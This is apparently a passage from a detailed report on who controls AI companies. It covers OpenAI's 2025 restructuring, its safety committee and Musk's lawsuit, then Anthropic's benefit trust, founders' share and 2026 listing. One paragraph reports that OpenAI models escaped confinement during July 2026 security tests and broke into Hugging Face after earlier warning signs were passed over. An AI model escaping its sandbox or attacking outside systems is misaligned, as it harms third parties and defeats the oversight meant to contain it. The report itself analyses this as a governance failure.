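| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, and more if OpenAI's value grows over tenfold in 15 years |
| Control of the for-profit arm | Nonprofit's directors ran it | Nonprofit appoints all its directors |
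| Decisions on safety and security | Mission comes first | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Other decisions | Mission comes first | Directors balance mission, profit and people affected |

Microsoft received 27% of the new company, and employees and other investors received 47%. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a stake worth about $130 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the world, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

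The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it owns even one, it has a majority of the votes for directors, so it could sell nearly all of its other stock and still choose the board. By contrast, a founder with ten-vote shares eventually loses his majority if he keeps selling. The other shareholders can remove directors only if holders of two-thirds of their shares agree, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

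The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists safety terms that are stricter than anything in an ordinary charter. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters. A Safety and Security Committee, made up of foundation directors, can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

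Elsewhere, the duty to balance three interests restrains directors very little. Fried and Reiter explain that a Delaware court will uphold the balance if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose a balance that some person of sound judgment would have approved. A director could therefore weight profit at 20% or at 80%.

OpenAI's terms are better protected than most founders' sunset clauses, because neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the California agreement alone. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) only requires the foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up its right to appoint directors. The state does not have to approve. If Attorney General Bonta or a successor objected, he would have to go to court in San Francisco, probably at short notice and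 against one of the most valuable companies in the world.

### The same people on both boards

The foundation's main power is to hire and fire the company's directors, and the two boards had the same members, apart from Kolter. Hedley told Obsolete that this overlap greatly weakened that power. It is hard to see how it could work in practice, since a director who voted for the company to launch a product would have to decide, for the foundation, whether to dismiss herself over that vote.

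The attorneys general knew about the overlap and required at least one more director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year. By September 2026, ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to appear on OpenAI's website.

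The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit arm. As a claim about the whole record, this is wrong, because the board's dismissal of the chief executive was a fairly strong attempt to impose the nonprofit's values, though it failed. Todor Markov, another former employee, was more hopeful. He noted that the foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission even when they also sit on the company's board, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

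There is some evidence since then that the committee is independent. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. In doing so, the committee used its power against OpenAI's commercial interests. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long, and a company can easily accept a delay that does little harm to its business.

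The hardest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their confinement during security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the decisions that led up to it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. On 4 July, the models crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed. Directors may consider only the mission in decisions like whether to resume, but there is no public evidence that the committee knew about this one. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have their own staff for oversight. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee's right to stop a release gives less protection if the danger arises during testing,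 before anybody has asked for its approval.

### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

Altman said the cap had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete replied that the caps took effect only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors would fight them only if they thought this might happen.

Both arguments have some merit. Having several strong rivals makes it less likely that one company will end up with most of the world's wealth, and makes it harder for OpenAI to raise money on terms worse for investors than its rivals offer. But if rivals will keep OpenAI's profits modest, investors would lose little by keeping the cap. Altman's argument better explains what OpenAI could get investors to accept than why humanity no longer needs the cap.

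The foundation's 26% is a different kind of claim from the one it had before. Suppose investors and employees together could have received at most $1 trillion under the old caps, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. (OpenAI has not published the true total.) The table compares the two arrangements, leaving out the extra shares the foundation receives if OpenAI grows more than tenfold.

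| Total paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

The new structure leaves the foundation better off than the old one if OpenAI does fairly well, but far worse off if it does spectacularly well. The extra shares would make up only part of that shortfall. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report that Obsolete cites. The foundation also gets money it can use much sooner, which the chairman, Bret Taylor, presented as an advantage.

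For the extreme case, Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, which would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old profit caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that. With 27% of the shares, it would receive about $8.3 trillion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, partly because he thought control of the company was worth 20–40% of it. That overstates the case if the caps were keeping investors away, because a charity can't lose trillions that its company never earns. But the foundation did sell its claim on the one outcome the founders had designed the cap for. They had promised the cap in 2019, when almost nobody expected it to cost anything. OpenAI removed it after investors began to think it might, and the attorneys general allowed the change.

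OpenAI's special rules for AGI also changed in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. It kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until someone verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first, Fortune (2025) reported. Those research rights can now end without any declaration by the board.

### Musk's suit and the planned listing

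Musk had given the nonprofit $38 million, and he owned a competitor, xAI, when he sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported that the nine jurors were unanimous and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict at once. They found that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed him three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so any harm had to fall after cut-off dates that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk argued that he understood what had happened only in 2023, but the jury agreed with OpenAI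 that he was close enough to the company to have known much earlier.

The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to the public. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Unless his appeal succeeds, a court may never decide the question, because usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue over its mission. OpenAI's directors approved the restructuring, and the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it.

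OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026. If the Class N shares survive the listing, OpenAI will probably be a controlled company as Nasdaq defines the term, with a charity in the position Musk holds at SpaceX. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's right to appoint directors and the safety committee's contractual powers will continue. The foundation would have to approve any loss of the Class N rights, but its directors are also taking the company public.

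### Drift toward profit, or guardians who do too much

Hart and Zingales expected shareholders and takeover bids to push a company away from its purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI guarded against shareholders, but its employees and main supplier pushed it away from its purpose instead. On this reading, the 2023 dismissal was a late attempt to stop a drift already well under way, and the directors may not have realised how weak they had become. The chapter acknowledges that this is partly speculation.

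If equity causes the drift, changing how employees are paid might slow it. The chapter suggests tying the number of shares staff receive to meeting safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that is itself drifting would be a poor judge. Such awards also usually run for about three years, and some dangers from today's research may take much longer to appear. OpenAI can't easily pay in cash instead, because start-ups offer equity when they have little else to offer.

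Fried and Reiter argue that directors like OpenAI's may do too much, whereas the usual worry is that they will do too little. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who can overrule investors and answer to nobody. In their view, the danger arises because no one can dismiss the guardians for bad judgment, or reward them for good judgment when the goal is as vague as benefiting humanity. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where a similar board fell out with the company's owner. In 2023, OpenAI's guardians nearly wiped out its investors. They also failed by their own standards, since Altman stayed, most of them left, and Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter think this could happen again, because the 2025 structure leaves similar people with similar powers.

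Fried and Reiter are right that the directors took an enormous risk and lost. Their claim that firing Altman made AI less safe is harder to establish. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened their departures. They also doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis. That is plausible, but such directors would have had little reason to do the nonprofit board's job of acting on safety concerns when doing so would cost investors money.

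The drift account explains more of the record. The promise to operate without a need for financial return disappeared in 2019, the cap disappeared in 2025, and the nonprofit would have lost control under OpenAI's first plan. The main change in the other direction, the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, came from the attorneys general. But drift doesn't explain why four directors were willing to risk the whole company in 2023. People with formal power and a sincere belief in the mission can act suddenly, and the directors had no smaller step that investors and staff had already agreed to respect. The safety committee's right to delay a single model is such a step, and the committee has used it twice without setting off another crisis.

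## How do Anthropic's benefit trust and founders' share divide control?

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, also let people with no financial stake choose most of the company's directors, through a trust. They gave shareholders a formal way to overrule the trust, which OpenAI never had. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, the founders also took a majority of the ordinary votes, so they can now win nearly every vote except the trust's election of directors.

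### The trust as Anthropic set it up

Anthropic put an early version of its benefit trust into its investment documents in 2021, two years before the trust was due to elect its first director. In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a new class of stock, Class T, for electing and removing directors.

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to the effects its decisions could have on outsiders. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors a strong reason to favour shareholders. Customers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company, but someone whose hospital shuts down because criminals attacked it with an AI model never dealt with the developer. Anthropic thought AI might affect outsiders on an unprecedented scale, so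 it wanted most of its directors to answer to somebody who would take those effects into account. It did not expect the trust to interfere in day-to-day business.

The trust has five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. After a year-long search, the company's board chose the first five: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and the heads of two global health organisations, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect each new one. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know its terms well but are not neutral about them.

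At first, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Its charter set the increase to three for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic reasoned that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as the company affects more of society.

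The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data. Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain major steps. They can't veto these steps and can respond only through the directors they elect.

The trustees' legal purpose is also broader than safety. They must ensure that Anthropic balances profit, its mission and the interests of the people it affects, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. Morley and colleagues list Anthropic itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders as those who may enforce the trust's purpose in court. Nobody on that list represents the public in the way that the attorneys general do at OpenAI.

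Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement, which is normally needed. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and explained that few people get such a novel design right at the first attempt. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains seats on the board, because the company will by then have more experience and the stakes will be higher. Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority must be.

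### Was the trust weak or slow?

Critics on AI-safety forums focused on this override. The trust exists so that its trustees can resist people who stand to gain a great deal of money, and if those people can abolish it, the trustees have a reason not to provoke them. Outsiders couldn't judge how serious the problem was without knowing how large a vote the override required.

Shortly before the listing, the forum user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no clause in the company's latest charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Under the charter, Class T could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops pointed out might bind the trust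 to choose directors in certain ways. If it did, the trust would have less control over its seats than the public documents suggest.

The other complaint was that the trust was slow to elect its majority. In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the trust had really elected a majority as promised and answered "Kinda." The appointment came more than a year before the four-year deadline. But Anthropic had raised $6 billion by about the end of 2024, so the trust could have been due its majority in 2025 if the board had promptly made the determination that started the clock. The directors who would lose their majority to the trust decided when to make that determination.

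The trust soon lost its majority, its one clear advantage, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, while the company prepared to list, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided any vote that split the board along those lines. The board may never have split that way.

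Anthropic defends the trust as an experiment. It said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to offer the design as an example to others. Finding good directors also takes time, and trustees can influence a company in ways outsiders don't see. These are fair replies to the complaint about the override, since an untested body with permanent power over a company could do great harm. They are less convincing about the empty seat, because the trustees could apparently have filled it themselves.

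### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its listing plan on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which the company sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
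| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Google and Amazon hold Class N, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted when he analyzed the filing on his blog, thezvi. Both companies own stakes worth more than $100 billion and supply much of Anthropic's computing, so Class N keeps two powerful business partners out of the general vote.

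The board has seven seats. The trust's single Class T share elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal. Class A and Class F vote together on the other three, and since Class F has 50.1% of that vote, the founders can fill all three. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, to two of those seats. Private investors filled the third through their own class of stock, an arrangement Anthropic created in 2023 so that the board would hear their views. The listing gave the founders control of the investors' seat and left the trust with the same number of seats.

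The four-to-three division may not be as clear-cut as it looks. Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove the Class T directors, and Mowshowitz warned that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, gives the same division of votes as the October filing. The late changes concerned the size and price of the sale. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, then sold the shares at $83 and raised their number from 825 million to about 980 million. It raised $81.3 billion, a record that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirmed, and another $26 billion in a private sale to six technology companies.

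### How the founders' share works

The Class F share is the fixed-percentage device that Palantir used, but without Palantir's requirement that the founders keep a minimum number of shares. If Class A holders have A votes between them, Class F has

(0.501 / 0.499) × A

which is about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares to buy a competitor, Class F gains slightly more than a billion votes. The founders' share of the general vote never falls below 50.1%, however many shares Anthropic issues or the founders sell.

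The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that after the sale each of them had about 240 million, which carry 1.6% of the total vote. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that if all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the general vote while owning roughly 10% of the company.

Ten-vote shares would have served Anthropic's founders nearly as well as Class F at first, since a 10% stake in such shares carries 52.6% of the vote. But the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company if nothing else changed. Ten-vote shares would then carry only about 17% of the vote, while Class F would still carry 50.1%. The founders can also keep their ordinary votes on shares they give away. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares now owned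 by donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity.

This lets the founders be generous without giving up control, much as Zuckerberg tried to do in 2016. It also reduces their own losses from mistakes. By the cost-bearing test, their part of a loss of 10 would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the charities that received their shares would bear the other 0.8. The founders presumably care about those charities, so they would still care about the company's value. But they would have less financial reason than most controlling founders to avoid an expensive mistake.

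Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share, though some decisions need a higher threshold. Any four founders can therefore control the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Amodei has no more say than Christopher Olah or Jack Clark and can be outvoted. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote on the share.

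If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes generally divide in the same proportion as the votes Class A holders cast. Suppose one founder leaves and the other six split three to three over a merger, while Class A holders vote 70% in favour. Class F's votes also divide 70 to 30, so the merger passes with 70% of the total. Ordinary shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders have no majority.

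The founders took this power late, as Anthropic prepared to go public. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan to give them extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had before. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relayed an estimate that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive at a listing in recent decades. People who bought Class A shares in November knew about Class F beforehand. For investors who had bought voting shares earlier, the terms changed after they had invested, although they also gained a public market in which to sell.

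### Replacing a director the trust elected

Suppose the board is deciding whether to release a powerful new model, and a director elected by the trust casts the deciding vote to delay it. The founders want to replace her with someone who would vote to release it.

A shareholder vote would not help them. Class F counts towards electing the directors whom the trust does not elect, so the founders' 61% of the general vote gives them no say over her seat. The other directors cannot remove her either, because in Delaware that power normally belongs to the shareholders who elect the director, in this case the trust.

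The founders could try to persuade the trustees, but three of the five would have to agree. The founders can't appoint more sympathetic trustees, because the trustees choose their own successors. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before filling a vacancy, so the founders would at least be heard.

If persuasion failed, the founders could turn to the employees. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders would need enough employees to side with them and use their Class E shares, which employees receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

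A dispute in the other direction would go better for the trust at first. If the trustees thought one of their directors was too close to management, they could replace him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees could not dismiss Amodei as chief executive, because they only choose directors. But the four directors they elect could dismiss him, and the trustees could replace any of the four who refused. Amodei would probably stay on the board, since the founders can fill his seat through the general vote.

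He could then appeal to the staff, as Altman did in effect in 2023, but Anthropic's employees have a legal role in overruling the trust, so they would not need to threaten to leave. This is more orderly than a mass resignation, and it lets both sides count their support before they act. It also makes the trust weakest when it disagrees with both the founders and the staff, as OpenAI's board did.

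Much therefore depends on what the employees want. Class E gives the most votes to people who have promised the most stock to charity. Because they will not keep the gains on that stock, they may be more willing than other employees to accept a delay that lowers the share price. But a lower price would also reduce what their charities receive, and they may trust the founders they work with more than five trustees they seldom meet.

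### When the founders' share lapses

The Class F share has no expiry date. According to Libnanews, it starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic buys the share back for nothing 450 days later, so the founders keep their extra votes for about eighteen months after the group falls below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end those votes.

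Class F keeps its 50.1% of the general vote until five of the seven founders have left, which could take decades. Each departure before then gives the remaining founders a larger say, so with three left, two of them could decide the general vote. Mowshowitz expects this control to lapse well after Anthropic itself expects AI to transform the world.

Class E ends when Class F does, so employees would also lose their part in overruling the trust. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board, with Class A holders deciding the other seats, and would have far more power than it does today. In this respect, the founders planned for a time when they no longer control the company, and they left most of the power to the trust rather than to their heirs.

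The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that after Class F ends, Anthropic will also divide its directors into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder has to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority. With the trust choosing four of seven directors, a bidder could not win a majority anyway, so the staggered terms would matter most if Class T were gone too. Even if Class T passed to someone with no duty to the mission, other provisions would still require directors to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

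### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic let shareholders overrule the trustees because guardians may be overcautious or misguided. Their main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give Ben & Jerry's its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their successors. Those directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and brand integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and for about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

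In July 2021, Anuradha Mittal, who chaired Ben & Jerry's board, decided over Unilever's objections to announce that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor became involved and the two sides went to court. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors had wanted to stop the licensee's sales, but in 2022 their decision led Unilever to give the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever separated its ice-cream businesses into another company in 2025.

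Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians harmed investors and defeated their own aim. They put OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in the same category and blame both failures on guardians who were accountable to no one. Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch", limits the damage its trustees could do to investors.

This is a plausible reason for an override, but Anthropic gave a different one, that a new design would need correcting. Anthropic described the override in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis, so the crisis can't have prompted it. The evidence is also thin, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. Only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind, and at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement worked for two decades. Unilever's losses happened during the dispute, but the dispute may not have caused all of them. Fried was also an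 expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

Fried and Reiter accept that the override also has a drawback, since trustees who are easier to remove are less likely to resist investors when the mission requires it. They add that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because unguarded competitors would take up whatever projects the guarded companies refused.

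The founders' share changes who the override protects. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a supermajority of investors could in principle remove Anthropic's guardians. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders can now remove them with the employees' help. If the shareholder override also counts Class F's votes, no supermajority can form without the founders, because everyone else together has less than half the votes. Public investors who fear a Ben & Jerry's at Anthropic could then use the override only if the founders agreed.

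### Seven founders compared with one

No single person at Anthropic has as much power as Musk has at SpaceX, where he alone holds most of the votes, chooses most of the directors and can't lose his job without his own consent. Amodei needs three other founders to win a general vote, the trust elects more directors than the founders do, and a majority of the board can dismiss him. If he died or left, his vote on the Class F share would not pass to an heir who had never worked there.

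Dividing the vote among seven founders limits their control less than it seems to, because they will often agree. They have worked together since at least 2021, two of them are siblings, and each owns nearly the same amount of stock. When they agree, their majority in shareholder votes is about as firm as a single founder's would be with the same percentage. A group may still be less likely to make certain mistakes, such as keeping a chief executive who can no longer do the job, because the other six founders could notice.

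The trust is the more important difference, and its independence depends partly on the directors it elects. Trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but directors can. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and one of the trust's choices, holds shares worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A donor-advised fund he set up told Anthropic it might buy up to $300 million of stock in the offering. Any gain in the fund would go to charity, and most companies pay directors partly in stock. Still, the directors who would have to vote for a costly delay are less disinterested than the trustees who elect them.

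Anthropic also uses its status as a controlled company, which it has because the trust elects most of the board. The Standard reported that this status exempted Anthropic from one of Nasdaq's independence rules, which let it put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic created the trust to be independent of management, but the trust's power to elect most of the board gives management this exemption. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, another of the trust's directors, make up the board's safety and risk committee, where the trust's influence is probably strongest.

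Anthropic justifies the founders' share mainly by arguing that the founders are the best people to protect its mission. It has also long warned about powerful AI falling into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals, and it told investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News, citing CNBC. Protos replied that public shareholders have to take the founders' fitness on faith, since they can't vote them out. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the design with that of The New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors.

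If the founders wanted only to keep investors from changing the company's purpose, it isn't obvious why they needed Class F. The trust already elected most of the board, and no purchase of Class A shares could change that. Class F may have been meant to protect the trust, since investors might have used the failsafe to abolish it and a founders' majority makes this much harder. But that doesn't explain the founders' power to overrule the trust with employees' help, which protects their judgment against the trustees'. The founders seem to have wanted a body that could outlast them and check their successors, but that they could still defeat if enough of the staff agreed.

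Whoever won such a dispute would still have to meet Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Google and Amazon have no vote through their Class N shares, but they are among the suppliers that Anthropic must pay. A board that wanted to hold back a profitable model for a year would have to find the money for these commitments elsewhere, even if the trustees, founders and employees all supported the delay.

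## Have AI founders treated control of the company as control of the AI?

Anthropic justifies its founders' share in a securities filing, which lawyers wrote for investors. Private messages are better evidence of what founders think control is for. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many such messages public, because each side released ones that embarrassed the other. The most useful date from 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 employees and its founders were already arguing about who would control a general AI.

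### The negotiation of 2017

By that summer, the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the talks. On 4 September, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the company. DW reported that Altman later testified that Musk had first asked for 90%. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

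In an email to Sutskever on 12 September, Musk described a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would each have a seat. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as investors and independent directors joined. He expected the board to grow to twelve, or to sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Four of sixteen seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else on such a board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

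Under the same plan, however, a new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk would have lost his majority when an eighth director joined, but at least three of his own four appointees would have had to vote for that person, so his control would have been temporary only if he let it end. The rule also covered removals, so his appointees could have protected one another, as could the other founders. Musk said in the email that he was very tired, and he may not have thought the rule through.

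Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that they had made a mistake. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. They expected him to keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended at the time. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

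Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company on track to build AGI would matter much more than any individual. Six years later, the employees' threat to leave helped bring Altman back, so Musk was right about OpenAI at that stage. Sutskever and Brockman were writing about a later stage, when the company could presumably do without the people who left.

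They had doubts about Altman too. They credited him with standing up to Musk on control when they had not, but said they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him and that his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they hadn't challenged Musk on control earlier because they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions.

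Musk answered the same afternoon that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Musk kept asking for control after the for-profit plan collapsed. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis said in October that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board, and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time. A nonprofit has no shares, so the extra seats would have given him influence but no financial return. The two men never accepted. In early 2018, Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, and he left the board soon after they declined.

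In his private journal in November 2017, Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting to a for-profit company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was worried about misleading Musk and never did so. But the entries show that the founders who refused Musk control also wanted a for-profit company of their own, which they got in 2019.

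### The founders' explanations in court

At the 2026 trial, Musk argued that he had wanted control only at the start. He reasoned that he would have provided almost all the money, and that new investors would have diluted his stake (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*, 2026). He called the talks "brainstorming". He also drew a comparison with Tesla, where he once had a majority and now owned around 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026).

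Altman told the jury that Musk had said much the same in 2017 but refused to sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but it might pass to his children. Only the people who were bargaining against him have described this exchange. Altman explained Musk's demands by saying that Musk was reluctant to trust others with important decisions and had made it a rule to join only ventures he controlled (Quartz, 2026).

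Musk's account is believable but incomplete. Founders' stakes shrink as investors come in, and his email predicted that his majority would end quickly. But at SpaceX, which he founded fifteen years before these talks, he still holds over 80% of the votes because he kept shares with extra votes. At Tesla, which has one class of shares, he spent the few years after the talks trying to win back some of the votes he had lost.

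Both men said they had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's control, and each accused the other of seeking that control, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The jury never had to decide who was telling the truth because it found that Musk had sued too late. The 2017 emails deserve more weight than the testimony because their writers, including Musk, were trying to reach a deal and had no lawsuit to win.

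### A quarter of the votes at Tesla

In January 2024, Musk posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes, nearly twice what his stake of about 13% gave him. He had also told Sutskever in 2017 that 25% was his minimum. Without those votes at Tesla, he wrote, he would rather build products elsewhere. He had founded xAI the year before, so he already had a place to do so. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that the warning might conflict with his duties as Tesla's chief executive.

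Musk presented his request for more control of Tesla as limited. He wanted enough votes to be influential but "not so much that I can't be overturned". *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla* (Gerut, 2025) reported that he worried activist shareholders could remove him. On a call with investors in October 2025, he said he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" because of bad advice from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise funds on how to vote. He was publicly linking his wish for more votes to the machines the company would build.

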